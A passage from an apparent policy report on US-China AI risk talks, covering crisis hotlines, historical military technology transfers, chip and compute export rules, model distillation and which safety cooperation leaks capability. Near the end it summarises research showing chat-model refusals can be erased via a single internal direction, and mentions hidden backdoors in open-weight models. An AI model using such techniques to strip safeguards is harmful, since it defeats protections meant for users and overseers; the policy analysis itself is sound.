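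That is a forecast. Their data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and deliberately leave out components and supporting technologies such as microprocessors, which AI resembles in many ways. Some military uses of AI may also be easier to separate than others. A system that helps to launch nuclear missiles has few civilian counterparts, though no government is likely to let a rival examine it. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) draws on his experience as President Biden's national security adviser to reach a similar view. He notes that missiles have detectable signatures, while officials would struggle even to list everything a given algorithm can do.

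Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments make rules about how countries use such technologies, since rules about what they possess would be too hard to check. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was such a rule, and it worked because a captain could see whether a gun was pointing at him. A rule against using AI for cyberattacks on hospitals or nuclear command systems would be similar, because the victim would notice the damage, although it might not know who caused it. The pledges to keep humans involved in nuclear and military decisions also concern behaviour, but a rival has no such way to check them.

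### Beijing's unanswered phones

The United States and China have had many channels for communication. They agreed to set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. A 1998 agreement on maritime consultations copied the yearly private meetings of the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, but the American delegation avoided that name because of its Cold War associations. The 1998 agreement also left out the signals that let captains explain their intentions at sea. The two navies did not get such signals until 2014, when 21 Pacific countries adopted a voluntary code that included some.

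These arrangements have failed when Washington most wanted them. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan. American diplomats spent hours calling Chinese officials who did not answer. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

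In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China refused. Its defence ministry said the United States, by using force, had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had already cancelled several military talks the previous August, after the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 China agreed to restore them.

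Many Chinese officials and officers see crisis channels as a licence for dangerous American behaviour. American planes and ships regularly operate close to China's coast, and Beijing thinks they should prevent accidents by leaving. If a hotline makes accidents less dangerous, the United States can operate there at less risk to itself.

The argument is coherent. Suppose a surveillance flight is worth 1 to Washington and has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a collision. Without a hotline, a collision has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a confrontation, which would be a loss of 10,000 to Washington. The expected loss from the flight is 0.001 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 2, so Washington doesn't send the plane. If a hotline cuts the chance of a confrontation to 5 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and Washington sends it. China then has to put up with a flight that Washington would otherwise have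 been afraid to make, and the risk of a confrontation is higher than it was without the hotline.

But if the flight is worth 3, Washington sends the plane either way, and the hotline cuts the danger by three-quarters. American behaviour looks more like this second case. The United States resumed surveillance flights off China about a month after the 2001 collision, years before the defence ministries had a phone line. So Beijing's silence has probably done little to keep American planes away, though it may have made each encounter more dangerous.

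Chinese officials may also fail to answer because they don't know what to say. The Communist Party controls the armed forces, and an officer who picks up the phone before the leadership has settled on a position takes a personal risk. If this is the main problem, the two governments could make the new AI channel work better by agreeing in advance on a simple first reply, such as a promise to investigate. Better procedures won't help if Beijing is withholding contact to pressure Washington.

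### What China lacks that Moscow had

Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to a hotline eight months after coming close to nuclear war. No crisis between Washington and Beijing has frightened both governments as badly. Sullivan writes that the Chinese are "inherently sceptical of US risk-reduction proposals", and that the single sentence on AI and nuclear weapons the two countries agreed to in 2024 took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere, so China had to differ publicly from a partner to agree, which Moscow did not have to do in 1963.

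The Soviet Union also gained prestige from these agreements, because they treated it as an equal. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, an American paper opposed to extending the idea to Beijing, argued that it would give China's navy a standing it had not earned, unlike the Soviet fleet, which had operated all over the world. That objection is weaker now that China has more warships than the United States. But equal standing may appeal less to Beijing if it comes with rules that accept American patrols near its coast. American and Soviet ships mostly met on the open ocean, where each side accepted the other's right to sail. China disputes what foreign forces may do in the waters where most of its encounters with the US Navy take place, so those encounters are more like the Black Sea bumping of 1988.

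Nuclear parity also helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree on arms control. Vaynman and Volpe note that China seems unwilling to discuss limits on its nuclear forces until it catches up with the United States. Parity should be less of an obstacle for AI, where China is only months behind. The harder problem is that competing private companies build American AI. Soviet negotiators could deal with the government that owned the missiles, but the American officials who talk to Beijing about AI don't own or operate the models.

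According to the New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues that political uncertainty inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. This is one reason to think that relations could change. Moscow accepted close inspections under Gorbachev, which fits her argument, but China has had the same leader since 2012.

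## Past technology transfers that armed a rival

Critics of technology exchange can cite several 20th-century cases in which a government sold or gave military technology to a country it later fought or nearly fought. These cases are good evidence that exchange can strengthen an enemy. Whether the transfers also made war more likely depends on how much time they saved the receiver, and on whether any government would have chosen differently between war and peace without the technology.

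### German tanks and aircraft in the Soviet Union

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned the country from making military aircraft, tanks or chemical weapons. *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, by the historian Ian Ona Johnson, describes how the army evaded the ban by moving the work to the Soviet Union. In 1925 the German army leased an airbase at Lipetsk, where its pilots trained and tested prototypes from six of Germany's seven remaining aircraft makers. The two armies also tested poison gas together and opened a tank school near Kazan, code-named Kama, which taught more than 200 German and Soviet students. Engineers at the bases took apart American, British and French equipment to copy it, according to War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*.

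Germany wanted a place that Allied inspectors could not visit, while the Soviet Union wanted money and expertise to rebuild its arms industry. Both also hated Poland, which had taken land from each of them. Students at the bases dressed the dummies on their shooting ranges in Polish uniforms.

Soviet factories made 26 tanks in 1928 and 3,121 in 1932. Johnson attributes part of this growth to German help, though the Soviet Union also copied British and American tanks. Just before the Second World War, most Soviet tank production depended on factories that German firms had built, managed or equipped.

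Germany trained fewer than 1,000 men at the bases, but they included 22 future air force generals, according to an article on the history site Brewminate. When Hitler took power in 1933, he inherited prototypes, tactics and officers who knew how to use them. He closed the bases that year because he could now do the work at home, and within two years he had tripled the army. Nobody has measured how much time the bases saved him.

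Johnson argues in the Nanovic Institute's *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson* that the partnership "eventually led to the outbreak of the Second World War". He says Germany's head start convinced British and French leaders that they were behind in an arms race, so they let Hitler march into the Rhineland in 1936 and take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938 while they tried to catch up.

This chain of events is plausible, but other governments could have stopped it. The Manchester Guardian exposed the partnership in December 1926, yet the Allies withdrew their inspectors from Germany the next month. France cut its army by 10 per cent in 1933. Johnson himself puts much of the blame on Britain and France for failing to work together. The partnership probably made an early war possible, but Hitler wanted to conquer territory in the east with or without Soviet help. Without Lipetsk, Germany would probably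 still have rearmed, but later.

The cooperation also strengthened the Soviet Union. German engineers had helped equip the factories that built the tanks Hitler's army faced after it invaded in 1941.

### Rolls-Royce engines over Korea

In the spring of 1946, the Soviet Union asked to buy Nene and Derwent jet engines from Britain's Rolls-Royce. Moscow suggested that if Britain refused, relations would suffer and it would lose the Soviet timber it needed, according to Air & Space's *The Comet Affair*. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that Soviet factories might be copying the engines within three to five years.

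Britain's Labour government refused to sell manufacturing rights for the engines but agreed to sell the engines themselves. It licensed the sale of ten Nenes in September 1946 and 15 more the following March, according to Hansard (1948), the record of parliamentary debates. It also approved 30 Derwents. A junior minister later explained that the Nene was no longer secret and that a refusal would have gone against the government's export policy (Hansard, 1948).

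Soviet engineers copied the Nene without permission. By October 1949 they were producing an almost exact copy in quantity, and squadrons were flying it in a new fighter, the MiG-15, so Bevin's shortest estimate had been right. The MiG-15 appeared over Korea in November 1950, often flown secretly by Soviet pilots, and outclassed most of the aircraft it met. After heavy losses in October 1951, American B-29 bombers switched to night raids. In November 1951, a minister told Parliament that British experts had examined parts of captured MiGs and found copies of the Nene, some modified to give more thrust (Hansard (1951)).

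In April 1953 Duncan Sandys, the minister responsible for military supplies, estimated that the sale had cut Britain's lead in such engines by about two years (Hansard (1953)). He was a Conservative criticising a Labour decision, and Labour members disputed the damage. One said that government experts had thought the Soviet Union could learn nothing new from the engines, a view that is hard to believe given the copies. Another, George Wigg, argued in June that Soviet engineers might otherwise have developed the German jets they had captured. Sandys's deputy replied that the Soviets used the Nene because it was better than any engine they had (Hansard (1953)). That is probably true, but it doesn't show how long they would have taken to develop a good engine from German work.

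Saving a rival two years matters most if a war comes before the rival would have had the engine anyway. If each year brings a 3 per cent chance of a war in which the engine would be important, the chance of at least one such war beginning in two years is about 6 per cent, so most transfers of this size would never affect a battle. Britain was unlucky, and the sale probably led to the deaths of some Allied airmen.

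The sale doesn't explain why North Korea or China went to war, though the MiG-15 made the Korean War harder for the United States and its allies. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 with propeller aircraft. China joined the war that October even though Stalin had said his air force would need at least two months to prepare.

### Soviet help with China's bomb

The Soviet Union helped China build nuclear weapons while the two were allies. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, trace the decision to Nikita Khrushchev's weakness at home. In June 1957 other Soviet leaders tried to remove him, and Mao Zedong supported him. That October Moscow promised China missiles, equipment for enriching uranium, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints.

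Soviet specialists could lecture only on a nuclear bomb designed in 1951, although Khrushchev later claimed to have kept no secrets from China. The R-2 missiles that China received were an improved version of Germany's wartime V-2, and the Soviet armed forces had already retired them. Still, 1,357 Chinese soldiers had learned to use such missiles by July 1958, and Soviet experts helped design facilities for almost every stage of making a bomb.

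In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev began to fear that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. China also stalled when he asked to examine an unexploded American Sidewinder missile, and eventually handed it over with its heat sensor missing. In June 1959 Moscow told Beijing that it would not send the model atomic bomb, which was already in sealed railway cars. By late August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home. China had completed only nine of the 30 nuclear projects that Moscow had promised to support.

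China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Shen and Xia conclude that it could not have done so that year without the Soviet agreements. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed to have saved China at least 15 years, a claim that *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects. Both governments had reasons to distort the figure, since Moscow wanted credit and Beijing wanted to show that it could manage alone. When the Soviet Union withdrew its promise in 1959, Premier Zhou Enlai planned on eight more years of work. China took a little over five, which suggests that it had already received much of what it needed.

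The Soviet decision to end nuclear help to China also did damage. A Soviet diplomat in Beijing later called it a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the Chinese bomb and left Moscow without leverage. *Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* counts the Soviet refusal to help China become a nuclear power among the most important causes of the conflict between the two countries.

The Soviet Union helped create China's nuclear programme and may later have considered a preventive attack on it. In March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri river, and the fighting killed dozens of men. That August, after more clashes, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. He may have meant only to frighten Beijing.

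The border, ideology and rivalry for leadership of the communist world would have divided China and the Soviet Union even if China had had no bomb. China's small arsenal gave Moscow a reason to strike before it grew, but also a reason to hold back, because a few weapons might survive and hit Soviet cities. The two premiers met in September 1969, and border talks began in October. We can't know whether Soviet help with China's nuclear program made a large war more or less likely.

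### CoCom and the Farewell documents

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to prevent such transfers to communist countries. By early 1982 it had 15 members, Japan and 14 NATO countries. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use technology, and each government licensed its own exporters. A member that wanted to sell a restricted item could ask for an exception, which any other member could block. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish a member that ignored the rules. The members dissolved it in 1994, after the Cold War.

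A CIA report in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) describes how Moscow got round these controls. Soviet agencies set up front companies in the West, which bought restricted equipment and shipped it through several countries to hide its destination. A spy working as a vice-president of a Polish government-owned machinery company in Illinois befriended a neighbour, an American radar engineer with money troubles. The engineer sold him more than 20 highly classified reports for about $110,000.

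Legal trade also helped the Soviet military. Western companies supplied more than $1.5 billion of equipment and technology for a truck factory on the Kama river, and Soviet troops later used trucks built there in Afghanistan. But the CIA concluded that Soviet and East European spies had obtained the overwhelming majority of the technology that mattered militarily.

Some of the best inside evidence came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. In 1981 and early 1982 he gave France about 4,000 documents from the KGB department that collected science and technology. They showed what Soviet arms makers had asked for, what the KGB had obtained and which officers were collecting it.

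The Farewell documents showed that Soviet collectors had used the greater openness of the 1970s to join trade and scientific delegations. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the material, recalled that one visitor to a Boeing factory had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. When Western governments refused to sell something, the KGB recruited employees or used front companies. Refusing to sell technology therefore made it slower and more expensive for the Soviets to get, but often didn't stop them. It also gave the West a chance for sabotage. Weiss wrote that once American officials knew what Moscow wanted, they arranged for it to obtain faulty chips and misleading designs.

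In *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, Gustafson (1981) argues that the most important question in the long run is whether the receiver can absorb a technology, spread it beyond a few showcase factories and improve on it. Soviet military industry did this well, but most imports went to weaker industries that learned little from them because of problems in how the Soviet economy worked. In those industries, he thought, the Soviet system held back technology far more than any Western embargo could.

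Gustafson supported controls on technology that had an early military use and in which the United States was clearly ahead of other Western countries. He expected controls on other technology to achieve little. In 1979, the United States exported $183 million of high technology to the Soviet Union, about a tenth of the combined exports of West Germany, France and Japan.

### Grinding machines and missile accuracy

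In 1972 the US government allowed the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont to sell the Soviet Union 164 machines for making tiny, very precise ball bearings. Such bearings have many civilian uses, but some also go into the gyroscopes that guide missiles. Washington had stopped a smaller sale in the early 1960s for that reason, but by 1972 it was trying to improve relations with Moscow through trade.

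Critics came to see the sale as a disaster. According to a text quoted by the blog WeaponsMan, the sale enabled the Soviet Union to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile and to make its missiles more accurate. Antony Sutton's *The Best Enemy Money Can Buy*, a polemic against Western trade with Moscow, has a section on American ball bearings for missile guidance.

Accuracy matters a great deal for attacking an enemy's missiles in their underground silos. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres. If half of all warheads land within 400 metres of their target, a standard formula gives each one a 32 per cent chance of destroying the silo:

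1 − 0.5<sup>(300/400)²</sup> ≈ 0.32

If half land within 200 metres, the chance rises to 79 per cent. A machine that halved the error would make a first strike look much more promising.

But the timing doesn't fit the claim about multiple warheads. The Soviet Union was testing missiles with several separately aimed warheads by the summer of 1973, about a year after the United States approved the sale, and must have begun designing them earlier. The machines may have helped Soviet factories make good bearings in large numbers and improve later missiles. But accuracy also depends on gyroscope design, computers, maps of the earth's gravity and years of testing, and no public evidence shows how much the bearings contributed. Defenders of the sale added that Moscow could have bought similar machines elsewhere.

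By the late 1970s, many Americans feared that Soviet missiles could destroy most American missiles in a surprise attack. The grinders could have made such an attack more effective, but it still would not have been a sensible choice, because American submarines would have survived to retaliate.

### American satellites on Chinese rockets

China began launching American-built commercial satellites in 1990. Its rockets were cheap, and the United States had been short of launchers since the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. American rules were meant to let China carry the satellites without learning how to build better rockets. Then several launches failed. In February 1996 a rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed near the launch site and killed at least six people.

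Insurers wanted an outside review before they would cover more launches. Loral led the review and in May sent China a draft report without the required licence. The draft discussed possible faults in the rocket's guidance system. Another American company, Hughes, had helped China investigate earlier failures.

In 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a Republican, concluded that Loral and Hughes had made Chinese rockets more reliable and that the lessons could also improve China's ballistic missiles. The same committee made the accusation of warhead theft that preceded the end of the nuclear laboratories' joint programme. Critics, including a group of scholars at Stanford University, objected that the committee had often inferred military benefits without demonstrating them. Loral later paid $14 million to settle the government's charges. Hughes and Boeing,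 which had bought Hughes's satellite business, paid $32 million. The settlements are good evidence that the companies broke export rules, but they do not show how much China's missiles improved.

Space rockets and long-range missiles have much in common, so the committee's concern was reasonable. But finding a faulty connection only makes a rocket fail less often, which helps a missile force less than a better guidance system would. China then had about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. If their reliability had risen from 85 to 95 per cent, about 19 would have worked instead of 17, which is unlikely to have changed either government's view of a nuclear war. Loral's help also came too late to affect the most dangerous crisis of those years, since China had fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan two months before it received the draft.

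### Arming a rival and causing a war

It is easier to show that a transfer strengthened a country than that it caused a war. Engineers can take apart a captured engine and compare it with the original, but to show that it caused a war, a historian has to know what leaders would have done without it. The case that a transfer caused a war is strongest for Germany, because Johnson can explain how faster rearmament affected the choices of British and French leaders. Even that case depends on what Hitler wanted and on what other governments failed to do. No comparable link exists for the grinding machines or the satellite launches.

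The sellers were also poor judges of who would become an enemy. The MiG-15 arrived in Korea only four years after Britain's first Nene licence, and the Soviet Union and China, allies when they made their bomb agreement, were fighting on their border within 12 years. A government can cancel future deliveries when relations worsen, but it can't take back what the other side has learned. This is a good reason for caution even when a transfer doesn't itself make war more likely.

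These cases are also not a random sample, because historians write about a transfer when the receiver uses it in a famous weapon or later becomes an enemy, and rarely when the equipment rusts in a warehouse. Suppose rivals make 200 transfers and a war follows ten of them. If historians write about all ten but only ten of the other 190, half the recorded cases will end in war, although only 5 per cent of the transfers did. To find out whether transfers raise the risk of war, researchers would need to compare all the rivals that made them with similar rivals that exchanged nothing, but nobody has a complete list of transfers.

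Secrecy distorts the evidence in the other direction, because a government that gains a military advantage from foreign technology has good reason to hide it. Few countries have had an insider like Vladimir Vetrov, the KGB officer who gave France files on Soviet technology collection. The known cases may exaggerate how often exchange helps a rival's armed forces, but they may also leave out some of the most successful transfers.

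## Can AI be shared without strengthening the other side?

Britain examined parts of captured fighters and learned how its jet engines had helped the Soviet air force. AI is harder to trace because it reaches the other country as chips, rented computing power, answers from models, downloadable models, researchers and papers. Governments can count some of these, but nobody has measured how much any of them adds to a country's military strength.

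### Chips

The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rules covered chips that could both calculate quickly and exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Washington extended the rules to cover the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 and then allowed them again in 2025, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

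In January 2026 the administration went further and began considering licences for the H200. The limit for these licences is based on total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, compared with about 2,400 for the H20.

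Chips qualify if they score below 21,000 and move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory, according to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the American think tank IAPS. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so it does not qualify. Exports to China must also stay below half of American sales. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips before they leave, and the US will normally refuse requests to re-export them to China from a third country, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

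Chinese companies have received far fewer chips than Washington has approved. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) explains that these figures are public only because the committee's chairman used a power in export control law to release them.

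In July an American commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had about 10,000 H200s each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

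Since then, the main obstacle has been Beijing. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because China had not approved large imports, according to two people who spoke to Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Bessent's remark that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s is misleading because the companies want them badly. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should run the models on Chinese chips.

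The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the previous quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the sale of most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the two people may have been wrong. Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China, but did not say why.

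Both governments have now restricted the H200, but weaker American chips still sell well in China. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. If Nvidia delivers them, they could matter more than the H200s that reached China, at least for running models that Chinese companies have already trained.

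### Rented computing power

Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on this with effect from 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China.

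The rule defines "significant" as a total score above 12 million on the same measure of performance, which is about 760 H200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have scored about 32 million. A Chinese company could therefore stay under the limit and still rent enough chips to repeat DeepSeek's training run in about five months instead of two. That many chips would not be enough to train today's largest models. The rule counts networked data centres together, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading one cluster over several connected buildings, though it might do so by renting from several unconnected ones.

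The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on. Many American-owned companies are exempt from this requirement. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issues export rules, said the new rule was meant to stop customers from using remote access to get around the limits on chip shipments. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The Treasury, which Bessent runs, also leads the AI talks with China.

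One argument for treating rental more leniently than sales is that the owner of a data centre can cut off a tenant in a crisis, whereas a seller cannot recall an H200 chip from Shenzhen. But a tenant who has finished training a model can copy it and run it at home. The owner therefore keeps much more control when renting out chips to run models than to train them, yet a general limit on computing power treats both uses alike.

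### Models

Customs officers can count chips, but distilling a model requires only an account with an American AI company, or with someone who resells access. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026).

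Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model.

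The purchase was probably small. At OpenAI's prices at the time, the whole set would have cost about $1,500 if each answer ran to 5,000 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. A company with millions of customers can't easily spot such a small order. Larger purchases are easier to notice, but a developer can spread them over many accounts.

China doesn't deny that its developers distil models. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials told Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The regulators replied that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against actual theft, but promised nothing specific. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages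 distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into factories, but doesn't tell companies to use American models.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

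The documents Reuters found show that the practice is widespread, but they aren't enough to settle this, because the published cases mostly involve smaller models and old teacher models. A paper from February 2026, for example, describes learning from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier. The companies with the best Chinese models have little reason to publish what they do. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers.

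Distillation explains why a country might stay a few months behind, because a student model needs a teacher that already has the skill, but it explains less well how the student could overtake the teacher. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. If Washington is right about how much distillation matters, American companies could widen their lead by policing their accounts better, but if the two people close to Chinese developers are right, policing would help only a little.

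Models also flow from China to the United States. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open-weight models. The congressional report on these models names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

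A Chinese open-weight model is as useful to an American arms contractor as to a Chinese one, apart from the risk of a hidden backdoor. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule to control the export of certain model weights. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Its November 2026 rule on rented chips, which tightened limits on the hardware used to train models, also formally removed the control on weights.

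### People and papers

The number of AI papers that American and Chinese researchers write together is growing more slowly than it once did. Stanford's AI Index for 2023 found that it roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 per cent in 2021. Wired magazine counted 141 papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions among the 5,290 at the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That is just under 3 per cent, about the same share as a year earlier. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American safety papers have no foreign authors.

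Figures on research with Chinese military institutions cover science in general, not just AI. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the House Select Committee on China counted about 1,400 papers published over two years that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had Chinese co-authors. More than half involved institutions tied to China's defence research and industry. This shows that universities' checks on foreign partners miss many of these ties, or that universities ignore what they find. The count doesn't show how much China's armed forces learned from the joint work, since anyone can read a published paper. A partner gains more from what isn't in the paper, such as failed experiments, working code and access to equipment.

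The movement of AI researchers between the two countries has probably helped the United States more than China. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, studied the researchers behind the best papers at NeurIPS in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Most researchers who come from China stay. The Carnegie Endowment tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 were still at an American institution. Those who leave take valuable skills with them, but if the United States kept all Chinese researchers out, its laboratories would lose a large part of their staff.

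### What can be separated from capability

All of these channels pass on general AI ability, which the receiver can use for any purpose. Cooperation on safety is supposed to be different, but how different depends on four risks that Bucknall and colleagues list. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more, expose secrets, or create openings for harm. They prefer cooperation on verification and shared protocols to cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations, and their reasons show what each kind of project could give away.

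Verification means checking a claim that someone has made. If China says that it trained a model on a certain amount of computing power, the United States would learn nothing about how to build a better model from a method for confirming this. Working together on verification would still carry risks. Designing checks that work inside a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security. One side might also build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

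Inventing a verification method together is safer than using it. Two groups of academics can design a tool on a test system that contains no secrets. But when a government has to let the tool into its own data centres, it faces the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Protocols are written procedures, such as how to report an accident or when to stop releasing a model. They mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them gives away little. The danger is political, because countries sometimes push for standards that favour their own companies. One protocol Bucknall and colleagues propose is a common definition of an AI incident, with rules on what to report and to whom. The new channel between Washington and Beijing still lacks such a definition, and agreeing on one would transfer almost no technology.

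Sharing evaluations can help the other side build more capable models. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to get the best possible performance out of it, and developers can use the same techniques to improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built similar instructions into their products. A good test of hacking ability also lets developers measure their progress in improving that ability. Tests of whether a model gives false or biased answers are much less risky to share.

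Bessent expects the two countries to share good practice in testing. Officials could safely compare who does the testing, how long it takes and what happens when a model fails. Exchanging the test questions for biological weapons or cyberattacks would be riskier.

Bucknall and colleagues don't give ratings for two other large fields of safety research, interpretability and alignment. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and its results can help people remove safeguards as well as understand them. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a pattern of internal activity that made chat models refuse harmful requests, and they could switch the refusals off by erasing it. But the models they studied were open-weight and already available to everyone, so joint work on such models would expose no company's secrets.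 Alignment research tries to make models do what people intend, and it is the hardest field to separate from work that makes models more capable.

The table applies the same risks to all six areas and combines the two risks about capability. The last two rows extend Bucknall and colleagues' framework.

| Area | Added capability | Secrets at risk | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Usually little | Chip designs, data centre security | Hidden flaws that fake compliance |
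| Protocols | Little | Few, if limited to shared knowledge | Standards that favour one side |
| Infrastructure | Some, since it serves any research | Details of national systems | Backdoors, misuse of shared computers |
| Evaluations | Some, from ways to improve performance | High for weapons and hacking | Access to the models under test |
| Interpretability | Some | Few on open-weight models | Ways to remove safeguards |
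| Alignment | Often large | Training methods | Uses in military systems |

### What both governments say they care about

Safe topics are useful only if both governments want to discuss them. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in 44 government and company documents. They collected the documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They marked each passage that mentioned a risk or a way of governing AI, then rated how far the two countries agreed. Two researchers classified each case separately and discussed their differences.

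They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. Agreement was strong on the need for users to know how a system works. For example, an American government framework and a Chinese safety standard both call for this kind of transparency. Documents from both countries also express concern about unreliable systems and favour consulting many groups about the rules.

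This method has limits. About two-thirds of the documents were Chinese, and the researchers relied on judgement and did not formally measure how consistently they coded. A large share of the American passages came from an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since cancelled. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and quote Vice-President JD Vance saying that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". They expect other American positions to last, including the export controls and a limited willingness to talk.

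Together, the two papers favour modest projects, such as common standards for reporting incidents and better tests of ordinary reliability. Neither shows that these would make war less likely. The documents agree most on topics that are mainly about protecting users, and a government can want honest chatbots at home without wanting to reassure a rival's military.

### When safer also means more useful

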